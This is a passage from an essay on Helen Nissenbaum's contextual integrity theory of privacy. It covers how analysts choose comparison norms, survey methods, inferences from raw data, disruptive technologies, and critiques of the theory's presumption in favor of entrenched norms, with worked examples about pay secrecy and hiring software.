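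Her example is a conflict between the Library Bill of Rights and the USA Patriot Act, a security law that Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Under the librarians' principle, records of what a person reads stay between the reader and the library. Under the Act, as Prégent describes it, a librarian may also pass them to the government. An analyst who uses the librarians' principle as the benchmark will flag a search company that gives its logs to the authorities, while one who uses the Act will find nothing unusual. Nissenbaum chose the librarians' principle, but Prégent says that someone working in the years after the attacks could understandably have cared more about security.

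The table below compares these choices with the newspaper and magazine comparisons.

| Benchmark | Company shares queries with advertisers | Company gives queries to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Library, under the Library Bill of Rights | Prima facie violation | Prima facie violation |
| Library, under the Patriot Act | Prima facie violation | Conforms, where the Act allows it |
| Newspapers, on the principle of open access | Conforms | Conforms |
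| Magazine subscriptions | Conforms | No clear rule |

The two library rules differ only on disclosure to the government. Neither allows a librarian to tell an advertiser what someone has been reading, so Prégent's second objection does not undermine Nissenbaum's complaint about commercial tracking. The choice of comparison context is a more serious problem because it can change the answer for both the government and advertisers.

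Nissenbaum also offers a way to choose between the two library rules. She holds that the prevailing norm should be the one that best serves the context's purposes. Libraries exist to let people read and learn, while catching terrorists is a purpose of the state, so an analyst can take the librarians' principle as the benchmark and consider security at step 5, among the general political values. Someone who thinks security matters more can still argue for it, but has to do so openly.

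The order matters because the framework does not require evaluation of practices that conform to a norm. Prégent considers the defence that evaluation will correct a bad choice of benchmark, and answers that a practice is evaluated only if it departs from the norm the analyst picked. This is a serious problem for an analyst who borrows norms and stops at the first match. It is less serious for one who admits that no norm exists, because the guide by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider calls for evaluation in that case, just as it does for a breach. The guide therefore gives an analyst a reason not to use a borrowed norm to conceal the lack of one.

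### Surveys of the norm in force

Researchers could look for the prevailing norm by asking people what they accept, and a critic might think this removes the need for an analyst's judgment. The usual method is the factorial vignette survey, which the technology ethicist Kirsten Martin adapted to contextual integrity, according to Kumar and colleagues. The parameters vary at random across vignettes, so researchers can estimate how much a different recipient or condition raises or lowers approval.

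In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018), Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues applied the approach to internet-connected household devices, which had few settled norms. They combined devices, types of information, recipients (including the device's maker and third parties) and conditions into 3,840 different flows. To measure how acceptable people found each flow, they surveyed 1,731 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The survey took less than six hours and cost $2,800. The researchers used the results to recommend design practices to manufacturers.

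The low cost is an advantage because an analyst who doubts a borrowed norm can check it in an afternoon, across far more combinations than a philosopher would think of. But with so many combinations, each flow gets few ratings. To get even ten ratings for every flow, 1,731 people would have to rate about 22 flows each. Survey designers therefore rely more on patterns across many flows, such as the average effect of a change in recipient, than on the score of any single flow.

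Vignettes can also reveal sensitivities that no one had written down as a rule. Nissenbaum reports from her work with Martin that people distinguish better between appropriate and inappropriate uses of location when researchers name a place, such as a hospital or a mall, than when they give GPS coordinates. The coordinates are more precise but mean less to respondents. She also reports that people have strong expectations about some information in public records, such as whether someone voted in the last election.

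Newer studies compare countries. Kumar and colleagues describe one by Vitak and others on privacy attitudes in the United States and the Netherlands. In one vignette, Instagram obtains a year of data on a person's physical activity, inferred from phone statistics, to infer the person's political views for a national database of citizens. Respondents rate both whether this use of their data is appropriate and whether it would concern them. The two ratings can differ. For example, a patient may accept that his doctor should report an infection but resent it.

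Gerdon (2025), in *Measuring Effects of Social Context on Privacy Attitudes in Cross-Country Comparative Research*, combines contextual integrity with a framework for comparative privacy research. He studies uses of data for public benefit, such as public health and infrastructure planning, and treats public attitudes as key to evaluating them ethically. If attitudes to the same flow differ between countries, a company that operates in both faces two benchmarks, and a worldwide average would not describe the norm in either. Nissenbaum can accept two benchmarks because she allows norms to vary between cultures.

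An average can also mislead within a single country. Suppose researchers ask 400 people whether a sleep monitor may send their bedtimes to a health insurer, on a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to +2 (completely acceptable). The average is 0 if all 400 answer 0, but also if 200 answer −2 and 200 answer +2. The first group has no strong view, while the second is sharply divided. A larger sample would not help, because the average is already precise. In the divided group its standard error is 2 divided by the square root of 400, or 0.1, even though nobody in that group answered 0.

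Researchers can solve the statistical problem by reporting the spread of answers as well as the average, but a division is harder to interpret. It may show that no norm exists, or that two groups live by different norms. The groups may also have different things at stake. People with insomnia have more to fear from the insurer than people who sleep well, but an average gives everyone's answers equal weight. Diamantis points out that researchers have linked expectations about privacy to age, gender and personal history, so a survey of people in the same context may not find a shared expectation.

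A survey also measures what each person accepts, whereas a norm exists only if people expect something of one another. Respondents could all privately dislike a practice they know to be normal, as many office workers may dislike managers reading their email. The general public may not know the norms of a specialized setting. A random sample of adults would probably approve of a nurse who keeps a bakery worker's diagnosis from his manager, but few would know the rule in occupational medicine that lets her tell the manager to keep him away from flour.

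Surveys help least with the newest practices. A woman who has never seen a sleep monitor can still say whether it should report to her insurer, perhaps by comparing it to her doctor, her landlord or her bathroom scale, but she chooses that comparison context without telling anyone which one it is. Her answer is useful evidence of how people will react, but not of a settled norm, because none exists yet.

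### Judging without a comparison

Nissenbaum came to doubt that a comparison was always possible. Her 2010 book, in a passage that Diamantis quotes, held that the methods for comparing old and new practices could also guide the assessment of "previously inconceivable" activities. In 2019, she wrote that she had met countless practices with no reasonable precursor, and that it may even be "impossible to locate" the norm with which to compare a new flow.

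Her example is mobile health, where fitness devices record the body in new ways and bring in new companies as intermediaries. A step counter may capture features of a person's gait and signs of trouble in the muscles and joints. A doctor who noticed a patient's limp would have to keep it confidential, while a jogging partner might mention it to a friend, but the company that makes the step counter is neither a doctor nor a jogging partner.

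Nissenbaum responds by making the comparison optional. An analyst can describe the flow with the five parameters and go straight to the three layers of the evaluation, though she accepts that this is "messy, uncertain, and burdensome". In her example of targeted advertising, the profiles that advertising networks build from online behavior serve the networks' interests, arguably at the expense of the people profiled. Studies have found discrimination by gender and race in online advertising, which is unfair. There is also growing evidence that targeting, and price discrimination in particular, reduces consumers' trust in online commerce, which arguably undermines the purposes of the marketplace.

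This revision addresses much of Prégent's criticism of borrowed norms. If an analyst can judge search logs without comparing them to a library, it doesn't matter that comparing them to a newspaper or magazine would have led to a different answer. Prégent quotes Nissenbaum's admission that the entrenched norm is sometimes impossible to find, but she objects to the comparative procedure.

Under the revision, the theory loses its quick test, as Nissenbaum acknowledges, because a practice with no benchmark can't fail a comparison. It also loses its presumption in favor of entrenched norms, since there is no norm to favor, and the evaluation then has to settle the whole question. The analyst still needs to identify a context, because the third layer of evaluation appeals to that context's purposes. For a web search, this revives the dispute over whether Google's user is a reader or a customer.

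Nissenbaum argues that this leaves contextual integrity no worse off than other accounts of privacy, or of social values generally, in which norms play a part. That seems right as far as it goes, since even the rule that a company must get a user's consent depends on a shared understanding of what counts as consent and when a company has asked too much. Still, a defender of consent can say that a company that told its users nothing has broken the rule, even if its product is only a week old. The consent theory can therefore be applied to a new practice before norms for it have formed, though its answers may be poor.

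### Data that means nothing yet

Nissenbaum identifies another problem: before looking for a norm that matches a flow, an analyst has to know what type of information the flow carries. This is difficult with modern systems, which collect a great deal of data that has no obvious type and derive new information from it. Nissenbaum compares this to a food chain, in which valuable facts are derived from less valuable data lower down.

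A comparison is easier to find when the inferred information is of a familiar kind. The American retailer Target, for example, used purchase records to identify pregnant customers. A common defense is that a company may draw any conclusion it likes from data it legitimately holds. Nissenbaum answers that the norms for shopping lists do not automatically extend to news of a pregnancy. She compares the purchase records to fertilizer, which farmers could buy freely although terrorists used it to make bombs. Even if the ingredients are harmless, that doesn't settle how a government should treat the bomb. Governments may even be right to tighten the rules for the ingredients, and she cites the restrictions that the United States placed on Social Security numbers once their part in identity fraud became clear.

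More recently, *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) argues that contextual integrity can't explain privacy violations in the many data flows that depend on artificial intelligence to infer things about people. This is too strong as a general claim. If Target's staff learn that a customer is pregnant before she has told anyone, the analyst can treat pregnancy as the type of information and Target as the recipient, and compare that flow with what people expect.

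The criticism has more force when the conclusion has no everyday name. Data brokers invent categories such as "rural everlasting", for poor, less educated older people who live in the country. No society has a norm about who may know that someone is "rural everlasting". Nissenbaum thinks the label deserves scrutiny anyway, because companies can use it to decide which discounts people get and what prices they pay. Machine learning can go further and sort people by how they respond to a sales pitch, without producing any category that a person could name.

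Nissenbaum calls the data at the bottom of the chain data primitives, such as mouse clicks as electrical pulses, GPS coordinates and readings from motion sensors. She compares them to a mark in wet sand. A passer-by sees a footprint, a tracker sees that the runner had a limp, and someone who knows about an escaped prisoner may recognize who made it. The mark is the same in each case, but only the later descriptions would fall under a norm about what people may reveal.

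Engineers run into this difficulty when they try to build privacy into a product. One manufacturer of lighting and temperature controls for large buildings insisted to computer scientists that privacy couldn't be part of the design, because its sensors recorded only heat, light and motion. But combined with a list of office numbers, those readings could show who stayed late and who was in the room with them. Researchers have also used smartphone data to predict whether the phones' owners were impulsive, in the sense of a personality disorder. When a phone records how quickly its owner answers a text, its designers may not know that anyone will use the delay this way.

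Nissenbaum admits that contextual integrity, which relies on the meaning of information, seems "at a loss" here. She argues that rival theories do no better. Theories of privacy as secrecy, or as control over one's data, apply to a GPS coordinate as easily as to a diary, but nobody defends a right to keep every piece of data secret in all circumstances, and explaining why some data deserves protection requires saying what it reveals. She thinks consent does not solve the problem either, since a person who agrees to share accelerometer readings without knowing what they show is merely picking an option.

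Her reply is persuasive about justification, because a legislator who bans the collection of motion data needs a reason, and that reason will refer to what the data can reveal about people. It is less persuasive about enforcement. If a law requires thermostats to delete motion readings after an hour, an inspector can apply the rule without knowing what anyone might infer from the readings, whereas an analyst who applies contextual integrity case by case has to know what the data mean each time.

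Nissenbaum seems to recognize this, since she gives up her earlier hope of protecting privacy flow by flow and calls for general principles. She argues that companies should let others inspect how they infer "home" from coordinates, and should answer for inferences that defy people's expectations. They should also have to show that their computations do no harm, instead of the public having to prove harm. A regulator could apply these principles before norms develop, but they don't set a limit on acceptable harm, and she doesn't offer a full set of recommendations.

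### Technologies that change the norms

Prégent goes beyond the problem of a missing benchmark and argues that analysts can't use contextual integrity at all to judge socially disruptive technologies, at least when they first appear. These technologies upset a setting's norms and values so deeply that people there come to live and deal with one another differently. Her examples include civil aviation, the World Wide Web, the atomic bomb, the contraceptive pill and the firearms that reached the First Nations of North America in the seventeenth century.

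She argues that the procedure measures a new practice by the norms and values already settled in a context. A disruptive technology unsettles both, and their replacements take years to form. An analyst can't use another context's norms in the meantime, for the reasons she gave against the library comparison. She concludes that nobody can apply the theory properly until new norms and values have settled, and then only in retrospect.

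Prégent's argument depends mainly on her claim that the technology has changed the context's values and their order of importance. Without this claim, Nissenbaum could reply that an analyst with no entrenched norm should go straight to the evaluation. Prégent says the change in values makes the evaluation fail as well. She also holds, following Rule, that people can dispute what a context's values are even in a stable setting such as health care.

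Disruption probably does not usually reach so far. A technology can disrupt a society without disrupting the norms that govern a particular flow of information. The contraceptive pill changed what many people thought about sex, marriage and careers, but a woman still got it through a doctor and had as much reason as any other patient to want the doctor to keep quiet. Even in the year the pill went on sale, an analyst could have found a breach of medical confidentiality if a doctor had told a woman's employer that she was taking it.

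General values still apply when a context's own values are in flux. Before anyone had settled what social media were for, a person could already say that it was unfair for a company to hide what it collected. Prégent acknowledges general values such as justice and autonomy, but she says that analysts have to adapt them to the context before they are relevant. That is true of difficult cases, where autonomy might favor either side, but less true of plain deception, which is wrong in most contexts.

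Her argument is stronger for a technology that creates its own setting. Before the Web, nobody had followed strangers from shop to newspaper to doctor's waiting room and kept a record of every stop. Even general values gave uncertain guidance about this tracking, because people didn't yet know what the records would make possible. The long delay before American courts protected telephone calls from wiretapping also fits her account.

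Prégent concedes that she gives no threshold for when a technology is disruptive enough to fall outside the theory. People often learn how disruptive a technology is only after it has spread, so an analyst who wants to follow her rule may not know whether it applies. In 1993, for example, a cautious analyst might have treated the World Wide Web as a form of publishing and continued to apply the theory.

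Waiting for new norms to settle is also a problem, because the technology and the companies behind it will have helped to shape them. A later verdict may simply approve what people have got used to. Prégent still wants new technologies assessed, but in a different way that measures how disruptive they are. She suggests this might combine ideas about social privacy with the study of how technology changes society, but leaves others to develop it.

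### Replies since 2025

Defenders of contextual integrity have hardly answered Prégent directly. In September 2025, Diamantis examined papers by Nissenbaum and her frequent co-authors, at least 55 people in all. Only six papers cited any of the critical works he discusses, which include Prégent's, and only one acknowledged the criticism in the work it cited, an older one. He warns that the database he used has gaps. Prégent's article had also been out for less than a year, which left little time for published replies.

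One study does respond to her by name. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) examines how governments screen air travelers with passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold. It accepts her limit on the theory but replies that her objection does not apply, because this screening is an established international practice. That reply depends on calling the practice established, and screening by algorithm may be routine for border agencies but quite unfamiliar to a traveler whom it wrongly flags.

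In *Position* (2025), a paper on language models, Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu take a more confident view. They argue that the evaluative stage is crucial for judging disruptive technologies, and that a technology may break existing norms and still be appropriate if it fits social values and the purposes of the context. This is a good answer to the charge that contextual integrity simply condemns novelty. But in their method the analyst still has to identify the established norms and check for a breach before evaluating the technology, and Prégent's complaint is that there may be no established norms to identify.

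Researchers have continued to apply the theory to new practices. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) considers AI companies that refer users' private conversations to the authorities on their own initiative. It divides the practice into five stages: the conversation, its detection, a review, the referral and the later use of the information.

Dividing the practice this way makes the choice of comparison less arbitrary. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to hurt his brother-in-law. The brother-in-law becomes a subject of the information, though he never used the chatbot. The conversation might resemble a diary entry or a talk with a therapist, and these imply different rules, since therapists in many places may or must warn someone in danger. An employee who reads the exchange may be more like a telephone operator who overhears a call,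 and a company that contacts the police may be more like a bank that reports a suspicious payment. No single older context has to fit the whole practice, though an analyst can still dispute each match.

AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, make even the parameters harder to fill in. In an account of its 2026 symposium, PrivaCI, a network of researchers who work on the theory, reports concerns that agents make it less clear who is sending and receiving information and may disrupt established expectations. Participants still valued contextual integrity for such cases because it considers information flows and community norms instead of relying on individual consent alone. This is a reason to prefer the theory to consent, but it does not yet provide a method for a community that has no norms about agents.

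A possible repair is to add a standard that doesn't depend on settled norms. Roemmich, Martin and Schaub, in *CA-CI*, combine contextual integrity with the capabilities approach, a theory of justice that asks what people are actually able to do and be. They add thresholds of dignity and make the purpose of a flow a separate parameter. They connect the result to the European Union's AI Act, which requires some organizations to assess the effects of an AI system on fundamental rights. A threshold can apply on the day a product appears, which would answer Prégent's objection about timing. But the threshold rests on a general theory of what people are owed, so where no norms exist, that theory would largely replace contexts as the basis for judging flows.

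## The presumption in favor of existing norms

In a passage of her 2010 book that Internet2 excerpts, Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity "inherently conservative" if the analyst only compares new flows with old norms, because every departure then looks like a problem. The evaluative step lets a new practice overcome the presumption in favor of entrenched norms, but the old norm still starts with an advantage. Critics object that many old norms are unjust and that favoring them protects the people who benefit from them.

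### Why an old norm should count for anything

In a sentence van de Poel quotes from her 2004 article, Nissenbaum calls a context's entrenched norms its "settled rationale" and says we ought to protect them unless powerful reasons support change. O'Neill defends a similar presumption for norms of every kind.

1. Norms that have lasted in a context tend to serve ends that the people in it share.
2. People often cannot say which ends a norm serves, or how.
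3. Someone who abolishes a norm without knowing what it does may therefore destroy a benefit by accident.
4. So a norm that has lasted should stand unless strong reasons support changing it.

O'Neill calls this idea a version of Chesterton's fence. The English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton advised refusing until the reformer could explain why somebody had put the fence there.

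Elections are a good example. The 2010 book says that voting practices, though imperfect, have more or less managed to keep votes secret, count them accurately and protect voters from coercion, all at once. Suppose an engineer proposes to give each voter a receipt listing the candidates she chose, so that she can check the count later. The receipt seems harmless because the information is about her and goes only to her, but an employer or a violent husband could demand to see it. Voters are safe from this only as long as they can't prove how they voted, and many of them have probably never thought about that protection. An analyst who presumed in favor of the old practice would look for its purpose before approving the receipt.

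The argument is strong when nobody is sure what a norm does, but it gives only weak support to a norm that everyone fully understands and some people object to.

The first step also needs support, and Nissenbaum and O'Neill support it differently. Nissenbaum relies on the idea of a settled compromise, which she connects to her choice of "appropriate" flow, rather than correct or excellent flow, as the standard. O'Neill argues that a norm may have arisen and survived because it has a useful function. These defenses are separate, since a norm can be useful even if nobody negotiated it, and a fair compromise can outlive its usefulness. An objector can therefore ask Nissenbaum who took part in the compromise, or ask O'Neill whom the norm is useful to.

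Norms can also last because people had no better option. Nissenbaum herself wrote in 2015 that many welcome new flows had replaced "suboptimal" ones, which had become entrenched because of the limits of earlier technologies, media or social systems. Before computers, for example, a hospital might have sent a patient's records to another hospital by post only because it had no faster way, even though the delay served nobody.

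### A false alarm and a miss

The charge that the presumption entrenches injustice covers two failures. The analyst may flag a good information flow because it breaks an unjust norm (a false alarm), or never examine a bad one because it fits an unjust norm (a miss).

Suppose employees at a furniture company have never told one another what they earn, and consider it rude to ask. Nissenbaum cites people's reluctance to ask coworkers about their salaries as an example of what informational norms explain. Then an upholsterer starts a spreadsheet, and anyone who enters their own salary can see everyone else's. The employees are both subjects and senders, their coworkers are the recipients, the type of information is pay, and the transmission principle is reciprocity. The entrenched norm forbids this flow, so the analyst must flag it as a prima facie violation.

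Flagging the spreadsheet as a privacy problem draws attention to a person who did not volunteer, though it may seem absurd when everyone listed did. Someone who defines privacy as control over one's own information would see no violation in what the volunteers did. But suppose eight people work in the upholstery workshop and the company has announced that their wages total $320,000. If seven of them enter salaries that add up to $277,000, everyone can work out that the eighth earns $43,000.

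On the other side, two women have a lot to gain from the spreadsheet, which shows that they earn $4,000 less than men who do the same job. The company loses a bargaining advantage, and some well-paid workers may face resentment. The procedure in the 2010 book includes equality and power among the general values to consider. The company has every salary on file, while each worker knows only her own. Nissenbaum remarks in the same book that information is a more effective tool in the hands of the strong than of the weak. She was arguing against the idea that surveillance would be harmless if everyone could watch everyone else, but the remark also applies here, because the spreadsheet gives information to the weaker side.

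The purposes of a workplace are harder to state, and analysts may weigh them differently. Resentment over pay could slow the work down, but so could suspicion caused by secrecy. A company does not seem to need to hide unequal pay to make furniture. An analyst would therefore probably approve the spreadsheet, perhaps on condition that the company stops announcing the total for so small a group.

The evaluation corrected the false alarm, but until then the staff had to defend themselves, and the company could tell them that they were violating privacy. If the considerations had been evenly balanced, secrecy would have remained the norm, although nobody had ever asked the workers whether they wanted it.

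Managers in the furniture trade have always telephoned an applicant's former employer to ask what the applicant earned, without telling the applicant, and former employers have always answered, though busy managers often skipped the call. The company buys software that sends the same question to every applicant's last employer, and offers each successful applicant 5 percent more than their previous pay.

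The software changes none of the five parameters. The subject is still the applicant, the sender is still the former employer, and the recipient is still the new employer. The type of information is still past pay, and the former employer still releases it on request without the applicant's knowledge. The flow fits the norm, so the analysis ends without an evaluation under the guide by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider.

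Yet the software makes an old injustice more common. Suppose a man and a woman are offered the same job. He earned $40,000 in his last job, and she earned $34,000 in hers because her employer paid women less. The company offers him $42,000 and her $35,700. Her offer is still 15 percent lower than his, although the new company never decided to pay women less. In the past, a manager who skipped the call might have offered them the same salary.

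| | The norm is just | The norm is unjust |
|---|---|---|
| **The flow breaks the norm** | Flagged and evaluated | Flagged and evaluated (the pay spreadsheet) |
| **The flow fits the norm** | Not evaluated, usually without harm | Not evaluated (the questions about past pay) |

The presumption directly causes only the false alarm, because it favors pay secrecy from the start. The miss comes from a related decision to evaluate a practice only when it departs from an entrenched norm. An analyst who dropped the presumption and gave old and new practices equal weight whenever they conflicted would still never examine the hiring software.

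### Who gets to settle a norm

Nissenbaum's idea of a settled compromise implies that the people affected had some part in settling it. McDonald and Forte (2020), in *The Politics of Privacy Theories*, argue that this is often untrue, because a group's most privileged members are usually the ones who can help set its norms. Analysts who use those norms as a standard will then misjudge the concerns of everyone else. One of their examples is the expectation that people use their real names on social networks. Most users may accept it, but members of minorities and people on low incomes may lose opportunities because of it, and some respond by censoring themselves or staying away.

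Their main case concerns open collaboration projects, such as Wikipedia and open-source software, which volunteers build together online. McDonald, Forte and their colleagues had earlier carried out two related interview studies, one with contributors concerned about their privacy and the other with the organizations that provide the projects' infrastructure.

The contributors worried about harassment, threats and damage to their reputations. A medical student stopped adding information about women's health to Wikipedia because she did not want the pushback. A software developer hid his location because he thought some people objected to his program on political grounds. Another contributor feared unwelcome attention in Iran, her home country, and asked "braver" non-Iranian friends to post for her when a topic might seem political.

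The service providers, by contrast, valued anonymous posting mainly because it let newcomers start contributing easily, and the dangers that the contributors described were not central to their thinking. The researchers then looked at public mailing lists where the English Wikipedia community discussed anonymity, and found that the views of vulnerable contributors seldom came up. They concluded that privacy concerns keep people out of the discussions where they could raise those concerns and help shape the norms.

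This evidence comes from interviews and an analysis of one community's messages, so it can't show how often privileged members dominate norm-setting elsewhere. But it does identify a problem for an analyst looking for the entrenched norm, because the more harassment drives out people who object to a norm, the more settled the norm appears. Suppose 100 people want to edit an online encyclopedia that publishes every contributor's editing history, and 20 of them leave because of harassment. A researcher surveys the remaining 80 and finds that 76 of them, or 95 percent, accept the practice. If the 20 who left all object to it, the approval rate among the original 100 is 76 percent.

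McDonald and Forte trace the problem to Walzer, whose theory of separate spheres Nissenbaum built on. They argue that his account of justice relies on the shared understandings of a community's members and has little to offer people outside it. They also cite the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin, who considered Walzer's reply that dissent can correct unjust traditions. Okin answered that dissent is less likely to appear the more completely one group dominates a society. A thoroughly unjust system might therefore meet Walzer's standard of shared understanding better than a partly unjust one.

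Okin's argument is a serious challenge to the presumption. In her 2004 article, Nissenbaum concluded that public surveillance violates contextual integrity and is therefore unjust, and even a form of tyranny. That injustice breaks a context's norms, whereas Okin describes injustice that people have learned to regard as normal. A norm may meet no resistance because it suits everyone, or because the people it harms have no way to resist. An analyst cannot tell which is true from how long the norm has lasted.

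Still, a norm can be good even if privileged people set it, as with medical confidentiality. McDonald and Forte's argument weakens the claim that an old norm is a fair compromise, but the analyst has to look at the norm's effects to tell whether it is unfair.

Nissenbaum anticipated a similar objection in 2019, writing that critical theorists might call her settled compromise a naive ideal and say that practices become entrenched because powerful people favor them. She did not deny this, but hoped that her evaluative analysis is as likely as any other method to reveal "the tyranny of convention", along with the balance of interests that norms often achieve. This is a reasonable answer for the pay spreadsheet, which the analyst does evaluate. But the evaluation can't reveal anything about the hiring software if the analysis ends before the evaluation begins.

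### From privacy to all of technology

The most detailed discussion of the presumption is the exchange between O'Neill and van de Poel over O'Neill's 2022 proposal to extend contextual integrity beyond privacy. Van de Poel credits O'Neill with offering a way to judge moral change, whereas earlier writers on technology had mostly just described it. Some of them had rejected assessing future technologies by present-day norms alone, but had offered no other standard.

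Her procedure has five steps. In the first two, the evaluator considers which norms the technology is likely to disrupt, including norms that apply across contexts. The third step covers the technology's effects on individuals' ends, and the fourth covers its effects on shared ends. Disrupting a norm is a prima facie violation, but not a genuine one if the norm was hindering the shared ends. In the last step, the evaluator decides whether the change is good or bad overall.

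The distinction between prima facie and genuine violations is meant to handle false alarms. If pay secrecy prevents workers from getting the equal treatment they want, a spreadsheet that reveals salaries does not reduce the workplace's integrity and may even increase it, since O'Neill defines integrity in terms of shared ends.

Van de Poel first objects that coal-fired power stations contribute to climate change and may endanger humanity's future, but did not necessarily disrupt any entrenched norm. Some energy technologies arrived when no relevant norms existed, and others reinforced existing norms, which people had developed before environmental damage was a major issue. An evaluator who looks for disrupted norms would therefore find nothing wrong.

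This objection reveals a weakness in the method that O'Neill borrowed. A norm reflects the problems that people knew about when they formed it, so it may not cover a harm that nobody had noticed yet. The objection does not count against Nissenbaum's original theory, which concerns only flows of personal information, not power stations.

His second objection, about power, applies directly to privacy. Political theorists of technology such as Langdon Winner have argued that technologies can redistribute power as well as goods. O'Neill acknowledged that powerful people may shape norms, which was one reason for separating prima facie violations from genuine ones. Van de Poel asks what happens when a technology strengthens an existing injustice without violating any norm. He thinks such cases are common among digital innovations and would stay "under the radar". The furniture maker's hiring software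 is an example.

His third objection concerns urgent change. He cites climate change and the blurring of contexts by social media, fairly new problems that entrenched norms may handle badly. Chesterton's fence protects people from removing a norm too quickly, but removing it too slowly is sometimes more dangerous. In an epidemic, for example, hospitals might need to share infection data with one another within days, and people could die if a rule against sharing stayed in place while analysts investigated its purpose.

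Van de Poel has some sympathy for caution, and compares O'Neill's position to a precautionary principle. But the precaution covers only the risks of change. Reformers have to show that a new flow is better, while defenders of the old norm don't have to show that keeping it is safe. If both courses carry serious risks, this asymmetry needs a justification. Ignorance alone isn't enough, because people may know just as little about the harm the old norm is doing.

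Van de Poel also doubts that shared ends are the right final standard. O'Neill uses "ends" for all of an agent's evaluative attitudes, and van de Poel objects that these attitudes may be mistaken, or less important than other moral considerations. He tentatively suggests the capabilities approach as an alternative.

### How strong the presumption should be

In a 2023 reply, O'Neill concedes that some bad technological changes do not threaten contextual integrity, even in her broad sense. But she notes that the last step of her procedure lets the evaluator appeal to ethical principles beyond contextual integrity. She imagines a society that prizes industry and wealth and places no value on nature. An outsider or a dissenter could find no violation by coal plants in the first four steps and still condemn them in the fifth by arguing that nature has value in itself.

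Her answer about power is similar. The evaluator examines a technology's effects on individual and shared ends even if it breaks no norm, so the harm can still be found in the third or fourth step. The evaluator may also discover that the society's norms were serving its shared ends badly. O'Neill thinks this discovery could lead people to reject the technology and adopt more egalitarian norms.

She then explains the limits of her conservatism. She thinks people generally have reason to look for changes that would serve their ends better. Her example is deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. For thousands of years, people could probably do little to prevent these deaths, but they always had reason to look for ways to do so. She recommends caution about deeply rooted norms, especially when their role is unclear. She also holds that evaluators must reason from the ends they have now, so they have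 no reason to return to old values for their own sake.

The presumption therefore varies in strength, and O'Neill gives three main considerations that weaken it.

- **Newness.** The older a norm is, the more likely it is that important ends depend on it and that society has found and reduced its bad effects. Some practices that people regard as traditional are fairly recent, and she mentions the nuclear family and practices around photography.
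- **A changed environment.** The more people's surroundings have changed, the weaker the initial reason to keep a norm. She added this rule in response to van de Poel.
- **Better understanding.** The more people know about what a norm does, the more confidently they can change it, even if it is very old.

She qualifies the first rule because a recent practice may already be deeply embedded. This may be true of digital technologies, so their newness alone does not make them safe to change.

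These rules work well for the pay spreadsheet. Everyone in the company understands what pay secrecy does, including the two women who discovered that they earn less. If job advertisements in the trade have started to state salaries, the environment has changed as well. The presumption is therefore weak even if the custom is a century old, and a modest benefit to the women would overcome it.

The rule about age is the least convincing of the three. An old norm has had more time to prove useful, but also more time to adapt people to an unjust arrangement. Suppose doctors in a town have for generations discussed a wife's illnesses with her husband without asking her. Under O'Neill's rule, the custom's age is a reason to suspect that it serves important shared ends, but on Okin's argument, it may only show how long wives have been unable to object. An analyst could treat a norm's age as a reason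 to investigate it more carefully before changing it, without treating age as evidence that the norm is good.

Understanding is a better guide, though it matters whose understanding the analyst relies on. The town's doctors might sincerely believe their custom helps families care for the sick, without knowing that a woman has stopped seeing her doctor because her husband would hear about it. McDonald and Forte's study suggests that people in her position may not take part in the discussions where an analyst would look for what they know.

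O'Neill's example of artificial wombs shows how far her evaluator can depart from tradition. A device that nurtured a baby outside the body for the first nine months might disturb norms about women's special role in raising children and threaten the bond that a parent forms during pregnancy. But an evaluator might conclude that some of those norms stand in the way of equality, that parents and children could bond in other ways, and that the health gains would be very large. The evaluator could then approve the device because it increases contextual integrity, even though pregnancy is as old as humanity.

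Her reply answers the charge that she defends tradition as such, but it only partly answers the objection from urgent change. A changed environment weakens the presumption, but evaluators still need time to find out how much it has changed and what the norm does. In the epidemic, the hospitals would need some rule for acting before the evaluation is complete, such as permission to share the data for a month while analysts study the effects.

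### What the evaluative step can repair

The evaluative step corrects the false alarm in both theories. Under Nissenbaum's three layers, the upholsterers get a fair chance to defend their spreadsheet. The remaining conservatism is a burden of proof, which matters mostly in close cases. If analysts adopted O'Neill's sliding scale, that burden would shrink for norms that people understand well.

In the current form of the guide Nissenbaum wrote with Shvartzshnaider, the evaluative step corrects the false alarm but not the miss. Nissenbaum's definition of privacy requires conformity to *legitimate* norms, so a flow that fits an unjust norm does not respect privacy, and her theory allows her to condemn the hiring software. But under the guide, the analysis of a conforming flow ends before anyone asks whether the norm is legitimate. Her 2019 suggestion to evaluate without a comparison does not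 fill this gap, because it concerns practices that have no precursor.

O'Neill's version does cover the missed case, because her evaluator continues through all five steps even when no norm is under threat. The drawback is that the search for disrupted norms no longer decides which practices deserve attention. In the coal example, the case against the power stations rests on an argument about the value of nature, and contextual integrity contributes little. O'Neill openly accepts this, since she presents contextual integrity as only part of the evaluation. Van de Poel also considers it a useful addition to the methods for assessing technology, so the two disagree less about its limits than about how much caution is wise.

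An analyst who wants to keep Nissenbaum's shorter procedure could add another reason for starting an evaluation besides a breach of existing norms. Evaluating every conforming flow would be impractical, because a large hospital passes on patients' information thousands of times a day and most of these flows are harmless. Comparing flows with existing norms is useful mainly because it lets the analyst ignore the ones that conform.

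Adding a sixth parameter, the use of the information, might help in some cases. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add it, and that she is increasingly persuaded. If employers had once asked about past pay only to check that applicants were telling the truth, and later began using it to set salaries, a use parameter would reveal the change. It would not help with the furniture maker, whose managers have always used the answers to decide what to offer.

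Analysts could instead evaluate a conforming practice whenever someone complains. This would take little work, but it would miss practices that people don't know about or are afraid to challenge. It would have exposed the doctors' custom if even one wife had felt able to object. An applicant who never learns that her old employer disclosed her salary can't complain about it, and the Wikipedia contributors who were most afraid tended to keep quiet or leave.

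McDonald and Forte recommend making vulnerability a central concept in privacy research, which suggests a better reason to start an evaluation. By vulnerable people they mean those who are more likely to suffer privacy violations and whose safety and well-being suffer disproportionately as a result. An analyst could evaluate any practice that exposes such people to serious harm, whether or not it fits the norm. In the furniture maker's case, this would mean comparing the company's offers to men and women for the same job. The comparison would take an afternoon, but the company holds the figures and has little reason to release them while the practice counts as normal.

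## When norms shift gradually

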